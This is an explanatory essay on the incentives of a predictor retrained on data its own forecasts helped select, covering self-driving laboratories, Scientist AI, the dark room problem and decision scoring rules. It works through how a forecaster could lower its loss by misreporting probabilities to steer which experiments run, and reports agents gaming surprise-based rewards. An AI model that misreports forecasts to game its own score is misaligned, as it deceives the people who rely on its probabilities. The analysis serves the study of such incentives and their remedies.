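# Incentives of a predictor retrained on data its own outputs helped select

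## How predictions come to select training data

Some laboratories now use a machine-learning model to help choose their experiments. The model forecasts the result of each possible experiment, and a person or program picks one based on those forecasts. Engineers later retrain the model on data that includes the result, so the model's outputs help determine what it learns from next. This also makes its accuracy score harder to interpret, because choosing experiments that are easier to predict would raise the score even if the model had not become better at forecasting.

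From here on, "the predictor" means the model that assigns probabilities to the results of experiments. Engineers retrain it on the results of the experiments that are run. "The selector" means the rule, program or person that uses the predictor's outputs to decide which experiment to run.

1. The predictor assigns probabilities to the possible results of each candidate experiment.
2. The selector combines those forecasts with anything else it takes into account, such as cost, safety or a random draw, and picks an experiment.
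3. The laboratory carries out that experiment.
4. A record of the experiment and its result enters the dataset. The candidates that the selector passed over leave no result behind.
5. Engineers retrain the predictor on the enlarged dataset, and the new version supplies the next forecasts.

### A laboratory that runs the loop

The automated version of this arrangement is called a self-driving laboratory. It combines robotic equipment with algorithms that use past results to choose further experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the cycle slightly differently, with separate steps for translating the chosen experiment into a protocol that machines can execute and for analysing the data, but its cycle also begins with the current state of knowledge and ends with an update to the model.

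LUMI-lab is a recent example, a system built in Toronto to search for lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fat-based particles that carry mRNA into cells. Few labelled data existed on how well such particles work, so the developers first trained a model on more than 28 million molecular structures to give it a general grasp of chemistry. The system then went through ten cycles of active learning, in which the model's current state guides the choice of what data to collect. It made and tested more than 1,700 new nanoparticles during these cycles, according to the University of Toronto, whose researchers led the study published in *Cell* in February 2026. UHN's *Drug Discovery with AI and Robotics*, an account from the hospital network that shared in the work, describes how the model recommends and prioritises candidates and laboratory equipment tests them. The resulting data then feed back into the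 model and refine later experiments, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

Lipids with bromine atoms in their tails made up 8% of the compound library but more than half of the search's best performers, which its developers had not expected. Bowen Li, one of the study's senior authors, says the closed loop can keep improving the model's predictive accuracy. He may well be right, but an accuracy figure from such a loop describes only the candidates the model proposed, unless the laboratory also tests others. None of this suggests that LUMI-lab's model games its own tests, but the full loop already runs on working hardware, so whether a model could do so is a practical question.

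People are even less involved in *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, where a similar system maps the conditions under which molecules in solution gather into droplets. People define the initial search space, and the algorithm then selects the experiments until the procedure converges.

### Why the loop matters for a predictor without goals

For a laboratory looking for better lipids, a distorted choice of experiments wastes time and money. The distortion matters more when people plan to trust a predictor because it has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing any outcome in the world. They proposed it because a highly capable system with its own goals might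 deceive people or resist correction to achieve those goals. A predictor without goals could still speed up research and check the actions that other AI systems propose.

In the same proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI which maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable. Their remedy is to train on a static dataset, with no feedback from the outside world. But they also want the Scientist AI to do science through a repeating cycle: competing theories are generated from the data, a separate program proposes experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, people perform or simulate the experiments, and the new observations are added to the dataset. That program is trained on data derived from the Scientist AI's own probabilities, so the AI's predictions help determine which experiments count as informative.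 Bengio and colleagues see a danger here too, and advise excluding experiments that tamper with the sources of information.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the match correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. His forecast comes true because he could influence the result.

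*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the proposal, treats each training run separately and fixes its dataset before it begins. If people later observe the consequences of the predictor's outputs, they may add those observations only to a larger dataset for a subsequent run. The paper also requires consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after its predictions are released. Under this design, an attempt to steer future data collection brings no reward in the current run, because that run's data already exist.

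That is a good answer for a single run, but a research cycle consists of many runs, and the forecasts of one version help determine what the next version trains on. Bengio and colleagues ask that nobody construct the data adversarially to produce a downstream effect, and they think such data is very unlikely to arise by accident. But even without an adversary, the loop routinely makes the choice of data depend on the model's outputs, so whether that dependence is harmless has to be worked out rather than assumed.

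### Two experiments and a score

An example with two experiments is enough to work out most of this. Experiment A succeeds with probability 0.99 and experiment B with probability 0.5. The predictor reports a probability q that B succeeds, and the selector runs B with probability q and otherwise runs A. A laboratory might similarly try a new compound more often when its prospects look better, and otherwise run a routine test. The predictor honestly reports A's chance of success as 0.99, so only q can vary.

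The score is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the result that occurred. Lower is better. The forecast of 0.99 for A gives a loss of about 0.01 if A succeeds and about 4.6 if it fails, because the predictor gave failure a probability of only 0.01. Failures are rare, so the average loss is 0.056. For B, a forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 whether the experiment succeeds or fails.

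Log loss belongs to the family of proper scoring rules. These are ways of grading probability forecasts under which honest forecasts score best on average, provided the forecast does not affect what is graded. Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster reports r. The expected log loss is

−p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to r to zero gives r = p, and the loss rises on both sides of that point. For B, a report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693, while a report of 0.2 or 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.916. As long as B runs regardless of the forecast, misreporting p cannot lower the expected loss.

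In the example, whether B runs depends on the report. The laboratory runs B half the time if the report is 0.5, but only one time in five if it is 0.2. The formula above still gives the right expected loss for each experiment on its own, but it leaves out the effect of r on how often each experiment is graded. The guarantee of honesty does not cover cases where r has this effect.

An experiment's selection probability, which statisticians also call its propensity, is the chance that it is the one run, given everything known at the time. Here B's selection probability is q and A's is 1 − q. The example sets the selection probability equal to the forecast only to keep the arithmetic short; in a real laboratory it would be a more complicated function of many forecasts. A selector that always takes the top-ranked candidate gives that candidate a selection probability of one and every other candidate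 zero. Anyone who knows the selector's rule and its inputs can compute these probabilities before the experiment starts.

### Which result, and the result itself

Lowering q makes B rarer, but B still succeeds half the time when it runs. The forecast has influenced which result the laboratory observes without changing the result itself. Suppose instead that a technician reads a forecast of 0.9 for B, takes extra care over the reagents, and so raises B's chance of success to 0.6. This time the forecast has changed the result. Economic forecasts often do this too, since a published price forecast can move the price.

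The two effects are easy to confuse in a summary of the data. The average share of successes over all the experiments run is 74.5% at q = 0.5 and 94.1% at q = 0.1. The share rises because the laboratory has stopped running the difficult experiment, but someone who watched only the overall success rate might conclude that the experiments had started to work better. Separate success rates for A and B would show no change.

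*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the same distinction for systems that recommend news. A change in which inputs arrive is a covariate shift. For example, an outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones. A change in a given reader's interests is a concept shift, perhaps because seeing a false story once makes it more believable the next time. The formal model of Bengio and colleagues uses separate variables for which statement the researchers observed and whether that statement is true. The A/B example contains only covariate shift.

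Either sort of change counts as auto-induced distributional shift when the learner's own outputs cause it. If a crash-prediction system trained in summer encounters snow for the first time, the resulting shift is not auto-induced, because the season caused it. Krueger and colleagues stress that auto-induced shift can be welcome. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, and it changes its own data when drivers heed it. In self-driving laboratories, changing the data is itself the purpose of active learning. Auto-induced shift is therefore expected in such a loop, but a builder would still need to know whether the predictor stands to gain from the shift and whether training can teach it to do so.

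### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues provide terms that distinguish those two matters. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. For example, a news recommender might be scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some types of reader are harder to predict than others, driving them away would raise the score, so the incentive is present even if the recommender never acts on it.

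A training method reveals the incentive if it would teach the behaviour at better than chance levels, given enough capacity and experience. The incentive stays hidden if the method takes no account of how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's readership. A method that runs several recommenders for a while and then copies the highest scorers can reveal it, because a recommender that has lost its erratic readers may be among them. In ordinary machine learning, a model would score better if it could fit itself to the test questions, and engineers hide this incentive by withholding the test.

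A trained model pursues an incentive when it performs the rewarded behaviour, as when a recommender improves its score by driving readers away. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training, a copying method, made the readership shift faster. A revealed incentive can also go unpursued, because the model is too weak to learn the behaviour or because another way of improving the score matters more, so good behaviour in one trained model does not prove that the method hides the incentive. Hiding an incentive also does not prevent the behaviour, since a recommender with nothing to gain from losing readers may still lose them by accident.

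The A/B loop has two suspected pressures, one toward predictable experiments and one toward steering the selector. With honest forecasts, the average loss is 0.056 on A and 0.693 on B, so a predictor would score better in a laboratory that ran only A, even if its knowledge of B never improved. The predictor could steer the selector by reporting a q below 0.5, which would make B rarer but worsen the forecast when B did run. Krueger and colleagues built a similar tradeoff into a deliberately simple test, in which a bad guess about one quantity raises the loss now but makes another quantity easier to predict at the next step.

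Whether either pressure reaches the predictor depends on how retraining works. Retraining uses existing records, each of which contains an experiment and its result but no information about the experiment that a different forecast would have led to. An incentive could therefore exist in the loop as a whole without being present in anything that adjusts the predictor's parameters.

A low forecast for B also doesn't show whether training taught the predictor to steer the selector. Suppose the laboratory has run B ten times and the predictor reports the share of successes so far. It will report 0.4 or less about 38% of the time by chance alone, and the selector will then run B less often, as it would if the predictor had learned to steer.

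## Why total loss falls when experiments are predictable

Even a perfect forecaster incurs some loss on an uncertain result. When its report r equals the true probability p, the formula for expected log loss reduces to

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This quantity is the entropy of the result, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The honest predictor's losses of 0.056 on A and 0.693 on B are entropies, and training cannot push the expected loss below them. The predictor's report adds a term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the report equals p and positive otherwise. If the predictor reports 0.8 for B, for example, its expected loss is 0.916, of which training could remove 0.223.

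The total loss of the loop is the predictor's expected loss over the experiments that the laboratory runs, counting any effect of its forecasts on the choice. If s is B's selection probability, the total is

(1 − s)(H_A + D_A) + s(H_B + D_B).

Better forecasts lower this total by shrinking the two D terms. A smaller s usually lowers it too, by moving weight from B's large entropy to A's small one. Once the forecasts are accurate, both D terms are zero and only the choice of experiments can lower the total. The total is 0.375 if the laboratory runs B half the time, 0.120 if it runs B one time in ten, and 0.056 if it never runs B. The second figure is about a third of the first, although the forecasts are equally accurate in both cases.

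A builder can check for this incentive without knowing the true probabilities. The builder can take the average recorded loss for each kind of experiment and recompute the overall average for other mixes the selector could produce. If another mix would have a lower average loss, the incentive is present in Krueger and colleagues' sense, as it will be in almost any laboratory whose experiments differ in difficulty. Recorded losses are a safer basis for this check than the entropies of the predictor's own forecasts, because an overconfident predictor makes hard experiments look easy.

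When experiments measure quantities such as the yield of a reaction, comparing their losses makes sense only if they all use a common scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, halving their standard deviation lowers the expected loss by 0.693, but recording the yield in grams instead of milligrams lowers it by 6.9 without making the yield any more predictable.

A compound that fails 99 times out of 100 has the same entropy as A, so low entropy doesn't imply success. In a search where most candidates are useless, many of the most predictable experiments test compounds that almost certainly don't work.

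A's low entropy also limits how much information it can provide, because a result cannot carry more information about anything than its own entropy. For A that is at most 0.056 nats. B could provide up to 0.693, depending on why the forecast is 0.5. If B tests a compound that either always works or never does, and nobody knows which, one run reveals the answer and provides the full 0.693. If B instead has a fixed success rate and the predictor starts out treating every rate from zero to one as equally likely, the first run provides about 0.193 nats about that rate. If B is a coin toss with known odds, another run provides no information about the odds. The expected loss on the next run is the same in all three cases, so an optimizer that looks only one run ahead would avoid B in all of them.

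### The dark room problem

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for years about the same pressure in the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. It holds that living things perceive and act so as to minimize surprise. "Surprise" here means the negative logarithm of the probability that a creature's model of the world gave to what its senses received. This is log loss, and free energy is an upper bound on it. A creature that wanted only low surprise could apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, but most animals don't do this.

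*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents this objection as a debate between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston answers by distinguishing two kinds of entropy. A dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations taken alone. The free-energy principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprise relative to the agent's model m, where the "model" includes its body and whatever evolution has built into it. An animal whose model predicts light and variety will find the dark room surprising and leave, while animals that evolved to live in caves stay in the dark.

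Thornton objected that minimizing surprise is compatible with almost any behaviour unless something determines where the probabilities come from. He imagined camera robots that film a football match and all minimize surprise, but assign probabilities differently. One looks only at local texture, finds plain areas of colour improbable, and wanders off until it reaches a back room with a tartan flag. Another understands football and flees when it sees a pink elephant on the pitch. Friston replied that evolution, or a robot designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy for its environment. In the conversation that Friston and colleagues published, Clark still doubted that this could account for everything important about a mind.

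Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, renewed the objection. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that even hunger, a seemingly obvious reason to leave the room, is easy to predict there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." They concede that an agent would leave if it predicted that it does not linger in dark rooms, but they worry that such self-predictions could explain anything. They compare this explanation to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky attacked as either false or empty.

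The same journal published two replies. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that agents hold optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and act to make them true. An organism's body and surroundings supply the initial expectations. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that minimizes free energy over a long sequence of future actions has reason to gather information now, because what it learns will reduce its errors later, so leaving the room can be worth a temporary rise in surprise.

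In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room, so it meets every bodily need. They call this the Homeostatic Room and doubt that anyone would stay. They argue that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the appeal to optimism brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. They also ask whether "the long run" means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species.

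### The replies applied to a predictor without preferences

Whether these replies succeed for human beings is still in dispute. They do much less for a predictor of experiments.

Friston's distinction between H(s) and H(s|m) depends on a creature that finds the dark room surprising. The predictor's score covers the result of an experiment once the selector has chosen it, so the predictor loses nothing by failing to expect the choice, and the thousandth repetition of A has the same expected loss as the first. Even if engineers also graded the predictor on guessing the next experiment, retraining on a long series of A's would soon lead it to expect another. An animal's expectation of food can survive months of famine because evolution built it in, while retraining tends to remove expectations that the data contradict. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) supports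 this reading: it gives different free-energy minima for agents with and without preferences, and its solution to the dark room problem relies on preferences for the states that a creature normally occupies.

Optimistic predictions fail for a similar reason. Van de Cruys and colleagues derive them from the conditions that an organism needs to stay alive, and a predictor has no such conditions. Because it has no body, every laboratory is already a Homeostatic Room for it. Builders could make the predictor expect varied and interesting results, but this would add a preference by hand and make its predictions somewhat less accurate. A predictor meant to give honest probabilities would not benefit from that trade, although an organism may.

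Klein (2020) objects in *Predictive Processing* that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" with which to explain motivation. This is a serious criticism of a theory of animals, but it comes close to specifying the kind of predictor that Bengio and colleagues want. We therefore can't appeal to motives to explain why that predictor would avoid the dark room.

The appeal to the long run carries over in part. Suppose again that B tests a compound that always works or never does. The first run of B has an expected loss of 0.693, and every repetition has a loss of essentially zero because the answer is known. Running A has an expected loss of 0.056 every time, which adds up to 0.672 over twelve runs and 0.728 over thirteen. An optimizer that minimizes total loss over twelve runs would therefore choose A throughout, while one that minimizes it over thirteen would start with B.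 Sun and Firestone's complaint about the unspecified horizon matters here because one extra run changes the decision.

The optimizer that starts with B would then keep running B, since no other available experiment is now more predictable. It explores only until it has found or made a dark room. Seth and colleagues describe an agent that keeps seeking information because that information will be useful later. The same holds in a laboratory only if the optimizer keeps facing new questions it can't avoid, such as when customers send in compounds to test. If the optimizer controls which questions come up, it can choose ones it has already answered. If B is a coin toss with known odds, running it is never worthwhile, however long the optimizer's horizon.

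### Agents trained to minimize surprise

In *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built the hypothetical optimizer from the dark room argument. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and an algorithm makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Here the reward came from a simple statistical model of the situations, or states, that the agent had visited so far in the current episode. At each step, the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the new state, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The model then updated on that state. The agent could also see the model's current parameters, so it could learn how its actions would change the model's next predictions.

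The average surprise in this set-up is at least as large as the entropy of the states visited, and equals it when the model is accurate. As in the A/B loop, the score can be improved either by making the model fit better or by arranging to encounter fewer kinds of situation.

Agents trained to minimize surprise often became skilled at keeping their surroundings familiar. In a small version of Tetris, a jumbled, nearly full board is unusual, so clearing rows kept the board familiar. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, doing as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. The estimated entropy of its states was 5.2, against 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for an agent that sought novelty. In a shooting game based on Doom, surprise-minimizing agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself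 at the edge, whereas novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

These successes depended on the environment. Berseth and colleagues chose unstable settings, where disruptions occur whatever the agent does and staying predictable takes effort. They note that in a static setting the agent may find a low-entropy policy trivially. A laboratory with A on its menu is static in this respect, because repeating a routine test takes no skill.

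The agents found shortcuts even in the games. Some of the Doom agents got themselves killed as soon as possible, because each new episode began in much the same state as the last. The researchers had to switch on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents could quickly stack pieces in a single tower and end the game before the board became varied, so the researchers cleared the board after a loss and let the episode continue. In both games, the agent could lower its average surprise by controlling when the data ended, without the skill the researchers wanted to see.

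Another environment tested whether an agent would accept more surprise now for less later. Enemies pursued the agent through a building with a safe room at one end, and the doors leading to it moved between episodes. When rewarded only for low surprise, the agent did not explore enough to reach the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors and ended up in the safe room. As in the thirteen-run calculation, its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower afterwards.

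SMiRL is good evidence of what an optimizer of total loss does when it controls its own data, but much weaker evidence about a predictor in a laboratory loop. Its algorithm reinforced actions that led to less surprise, while ordinary retraining fits a predictor to results already on record. The scores also differ slightly. SMiRL's model was scored on predicting which state would come next, so an unfamiliar state increased its loss. A laboratory predictor is scored only on the result of an experiment, so an unfamiliar experiment adds no loss if its result is obvious.

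### The noisy television

Reversing the sign of the reward produces the opposite failure. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and rewarded them only for errors in predicting what would happen next. With one way of representing the screen, the agents collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although the points played no part in their training. Death sent the agents back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well, so they tended to avoid dying, whereas the Doom agents in SMiRL sought death for the same reason.

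But prediction error includes entropy as well as ignorance, and training does not reduce the entropy. An agent that seeks error can get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, where every frame is unpredictable and watching teaches nothing. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) mentions a coin flip as another such trap. Experiment B becomes the same trap once the predictor has learned its odds. A selector that picks the experiment with the largest expected error would run B for ever, since 0.693 is more than 0.056.

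The problem gets worse if the agent can produce the noise itself. Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent controlled into a maze, and found that such an agent can reward itself without making progress. One proposed remedy was to measure error only on features of the scene that the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent controls the television, because it can then affect the noise. A selector that can choose contaminated samples or a badly calibrated instrument can also produce its own noise.

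Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, and the same year he suggested a better idea, rewarding the reduction in error after a training step. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) refine this idea in *Curiosity-Critic*. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain on each kind of event once the main model has finished learning, and they reward the agent for the current error minus that estimate. In a simple grid world with both learnable and random events, their agent learned faster and ended with a more accurate model than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rarely seen places.

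The table applies these rules to the A/B loop. The forecast for A is correct throughout, and B's true success rate is 0.5.

| What the selector seeks | Value of A | Value of B when its forecast is 0.8 | Value of B when its forecast is 0.5 | What the selector does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | 0.056 | 0.916 | 0.693 | Always runs A |
| Highest expected loss | 0.056 | 0.916 | 0.693 | Always runs B |
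| Largest removable loss | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | Runs B until the forecast is right, then has no preference |

Seeking removable loss is the best of these rules for learning from experiments, but it needs an estimate of the loss floor. Bhaskara and Wang include in their floor any error that the particular model cannot reduce, which they regard as an efficient use of a limited model. In a laboratory, however, an experiment whose pattern is too complicated for the current predictor looks the same as pure noise. The selector would avoid it, even though a larger model or a new theory might explain it.

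The table concerns a selector, and other parts of the loop may have different incentives. The program that proposes experiments for Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would favour B as long as B could still provide new information. The predictor in the same loop would still have a lower loss if the program switched to A, but it could influence the choice only through its forecasts. A manager can also move the laboratory towards A by keeping whichever selector settings gave the lowest average loss last month, even if the predictor is honest and the selector's rule favours information.

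## How a forecast can steer which experiment is run

In the A/B loop, the predictor has considerable control over which option is selected, because q is both its forecast for B and the probability that B is selected. Training may never produce a forecaster that knows this and cares only about a low total loss, but simple arithmetic shows what such a forecaster could gain.

If the report is q, the total loss is

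L(q) = q[−0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q)] + (1 − q) × 0.056.

The expression in square brackets is the expected loss on B. Reporting 0.1 gives a total of 0.171, less than half the 0.375 from an honest report. As q approaches zero, the first term also approaches zero, because q shrinks faster than −ln q grows, and the total approaches 0.056.

A report of 0.1 raises the expected loss on B from 0.693 to 1.204. But the laboratory now runs B only one time in ten, so the extra 0.511 adds 0.051 to the total, while running B less often lowers the total by 0.255.

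Smaller misreports also reduce the total loss. If the forecaster lowers the report from 0.5 by a small amount d, the loss on B rises by about 2d², while the total falls by about 0.64d. For example, a report of 0.4 raises the loss on B by 0.020 and lowers the total to 0.319. The total keeps falling as the report q drops to 0.

The predictor therefore does best by reporting that B will certainly fail. Log loss normally makes certainty risky, because the loss is infinite if an event given zero probability happens. But here the forecast leads the laboratory never to run B, so no result can refute it.

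Which lie helps the forecaster depends on how the laboratory chooses experiments. Suppose the laboratory wants informative experiments, so it always runs the one whose forecast is closest to 0.5. If the forecasts are honest, it runs B and the forecaster's loss is 0.693. If the forecaster claims to be 99.9% sure that B will succeed, the laboratory runs A instead and the loss drops to 0.056. The forecaster can therefore also manipulate a rule that selects for uncertainty, but it has to feign confidence rather than pessimism.

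### When nobody sees the other results

Economists and computer scientists have also encountered this problem when a decision maker pays experts for forecasts. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which each option has its own prediction market and the organiser cancels every market except the one for the option taken. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement does not reward honest forecasts.

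*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats their example. One option leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.693. By reporting 0.2 for the better option, the forecaster gets the worse one chosen and lowers the expected loss to 0.562. The false forecast doesn't add to the loss, because only the forecast for the chosen option is scored.

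Othman and Sandholm's general result covers a single forecaster and a decision maker who always takes the option with the most attractive forecast. They show that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the decision maker takes the best option and that the forecaster is honest about it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change any score.

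With two possible outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function of the true probability, so its graph curves upward like a bowl. If the rule is also symmetric, the lowest point is at 0.5. The forecaster therefore expects a better score from an option with a 25% chance of success than from one with a 50% chance, and can get the first option chosen by understating the other option's chance of success.

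Hudson describes a hospital where a forecaster's incentive to score well could lead to patients' deaths. Some intensive-care patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Deaths are easier to predict among untreated patients, with an entropy of 0.325 against 0.500 for treated ones. The forecaster can therefore get a better expected score by saying that the chance of death is 90% without extra care and even higher with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so the results match the forecast for untreated patients, and the false forecast for treated patients is never tested.

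A forecaster may steer a decision towards an option because the current forecast for it is wrong, rather than because the option is predictable. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a company choosing between solar and wind energy with the help of a market that pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this truthfully, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for the correction.

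### Dividing the loss by the selection probability

Chen and colleagues, who published parts of this work in 2011, restore the incentive to forecast honestly with two changes. The decision maker gives every option a positive chance of selection, whatever the forecasts, and divides the chosen option's score by its probability of selection. Statisticians use the same division, called inverse-propensity weighting, to correct unrepresentative samples.

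To see why it works, let R(a) be the selection probability of experiment a, and let S be the expected score for the forecast about a under a strictly proper rule. The laboratory runs a with probability R(a) and then awards the score divided by R(a), so a contributes

R(a) × S / R(a) = S

to the expected total. The total is the sum of the ordinary scores for all the experiments, as if the laboratory had run every one of them. The forecaster can still change R(a), but gains nothing by it, because R(a) has cancelled out. Honesty about each experiment is the unique best policy. The theorem assumes that forecasters maximize their expected score and know that the selector will give every option a chance.

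Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen if honesty is to be the unique best report and the expected score is not to depend on how the decision maker chooses. Suppose that after some set of forecasts the selector never runs experiment a, and that two forecasters disagree only about a. No result can distinguish them, so every report has the same expected score for both. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, but it cannot be honest for both.

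In the A/B loop, the builder divides the loss on B by q and the loss on A by 1 − q. The expected total becomes

−0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q) + 0.056.

Its derivative, −0.5/q + 0.5/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.5, and the total rises as q moves away from 0.5 in either direction. The table compares the two totals.

| Report for B | Expected loss when B runs | Total without weights | Total with weights |
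|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.744 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.749 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.319 | 0.770 |
| 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.228 | 0.972 |
| 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.171 | 1.260 |
| 0.01 | 2.308 | 0.079 | 2.364 |
| 0 | B never runs | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The last row shows a loophole. A report of 0.01 gives a very high total under the weights, but a report of exactly zero gives the lowest total, because the laboratory never runs B and there is no loss to divide. This selector breaks the theorem's condition at q = 0, where B has no chance of selection. For a single expert, Chen and colleagues allow this chance to be zero at a few exceptional forecasts, but only if the scoring rule satisfies a further condition there, which log loss does not.

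Reports slightly above zero satisfy the condition but are hard to catch. If the forecaster reports 0.001, a success on B incurs a weighted loss of about 6,900. That loss is recorded only if the laboratory runs B, and there is a 37% chance that it never runs B in a thousand experiments. In that case, the dishonest forecaster's recorded loss would average about 0.056 per experiment, far below the 0.749 that an honest forecaster expects. The incentive is correct on average, but an engineer comparing two predictors on a few hundred results could easily prefer the dishonest one.

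The obvious repair is to keep the probability of running B between 0.05 and 0.95. The selector uses q when it lies within these limits and the nearer limit otherwise, and the builder divides by the probability the selector actually used. The report of zero then has an infinite expected loss, because B still runs one time in twenty. At that rate, the chance that B is never run in a hundred experiments is 0.6%, compared with 90% for the report of 0.001 without these limits.

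Chen and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing sometimes requires the decision maker to take an option even after learning that it is bad. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to this and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. These objections are serious for a company choosing an energy source but less so for a laboratory. A wasted run uses up some reagents and machine time, and a selector that is a computer program can record its probabilities exactly. The objections are serious in a laboratory too when a person makes the final choice by judgement or when one of the candidate experiments is dangerous.

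Decision scoring rules can also train software. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used them in simulations where several learning agents each held part of the information needed to choose an action.

For the theorem, Chen and colleagues assume a myopic expert, who cares only about the score for the current forecast. A forecaster who expects to forecast again has a reason to influence which experiment is run, because the results can improve later forecasts. With the weights in place, such a forecaster gains nothing from favoring easy experiments, but may still distort a forecast to get an instructive one chosen. This is a milder fault, since the laboratory also wants to learn, but the forecaster is still not being fully honest.

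The weights also don't help when a forecast changes the result itself, as with the technician who took extra care over B. Suppose B's chance of success rises steadily from 0.5 at a forecast of zero to 0.6 at a forecast of 0.9. A forecast of about 0.563 then matches the chance of success it produces. But the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 0.571, because a more confident forecast also makes the result slightly more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, shows that this gap is typical. If the forecast's influence on the result is bounded, a suitable scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for two possible outcomes, but no rule can do so in general for three or more. The paper's simulations with the quadratic score often produced errors of more than 5 to 10%.

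### When the laboratory always follows the advice

A laboratory that refuses to randomize could ask for a recommendation instead. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its outcome, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They call a scoring rule proper if the expert maximizes its expected score by recommending the option with the highest expected utility for the decision maker and forecasting its outcome honestly.

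A proper rule can reward accuracy about the recommended option's expected utility, but not about anything else in its outcome. That is, a false forecast that implies the same expected utility as the true one earns the same expected score. The proof assumes that this expected utility lies strictly between the best and worst possible values, and that the false forecast gives some probability to everything that could really happen.

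The proof begins with two options of equal expected utility. If honest forecasts earned a higher expected score on one of them, the expert would still prefer that option after it became slightly worse, and would recommend the wrong one. Honest forecasts of equally good options must therefore earn the same expected score, c. Suppose the true distribution P and a false forecast F have the same expected utility. One can write F as a mixture of P and a third distribution, Q, with that same expected utility. If F were true, reporting it would earn c, which is a weighted average of what reporting F earns when P is true and when Q is true. Neither of those scores can exceed c, because the rule is proper and an honest report would earn c in either case. Both must therefore equal c, so the expert loses nothing by reporting F when P is true.

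Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In a simple version, the expert states a value m and receives m·y − m²/2 if the outcome is worth y. For an option worth μ on average, the expert does best by stating m = μ, which earns μ²/2 on average. The expert therefore states the value truthfully and, as long as values are positive, recommends the most valuable option. Suppose a success on B is worth 10, a success on A is worth 1 and failures are worth nothing. Recommending B then earns 12.5 on average and recommending A earns 0.49, whereas under the quadratic accuracy score B would earn only 0.5 and A would earn 0.98.

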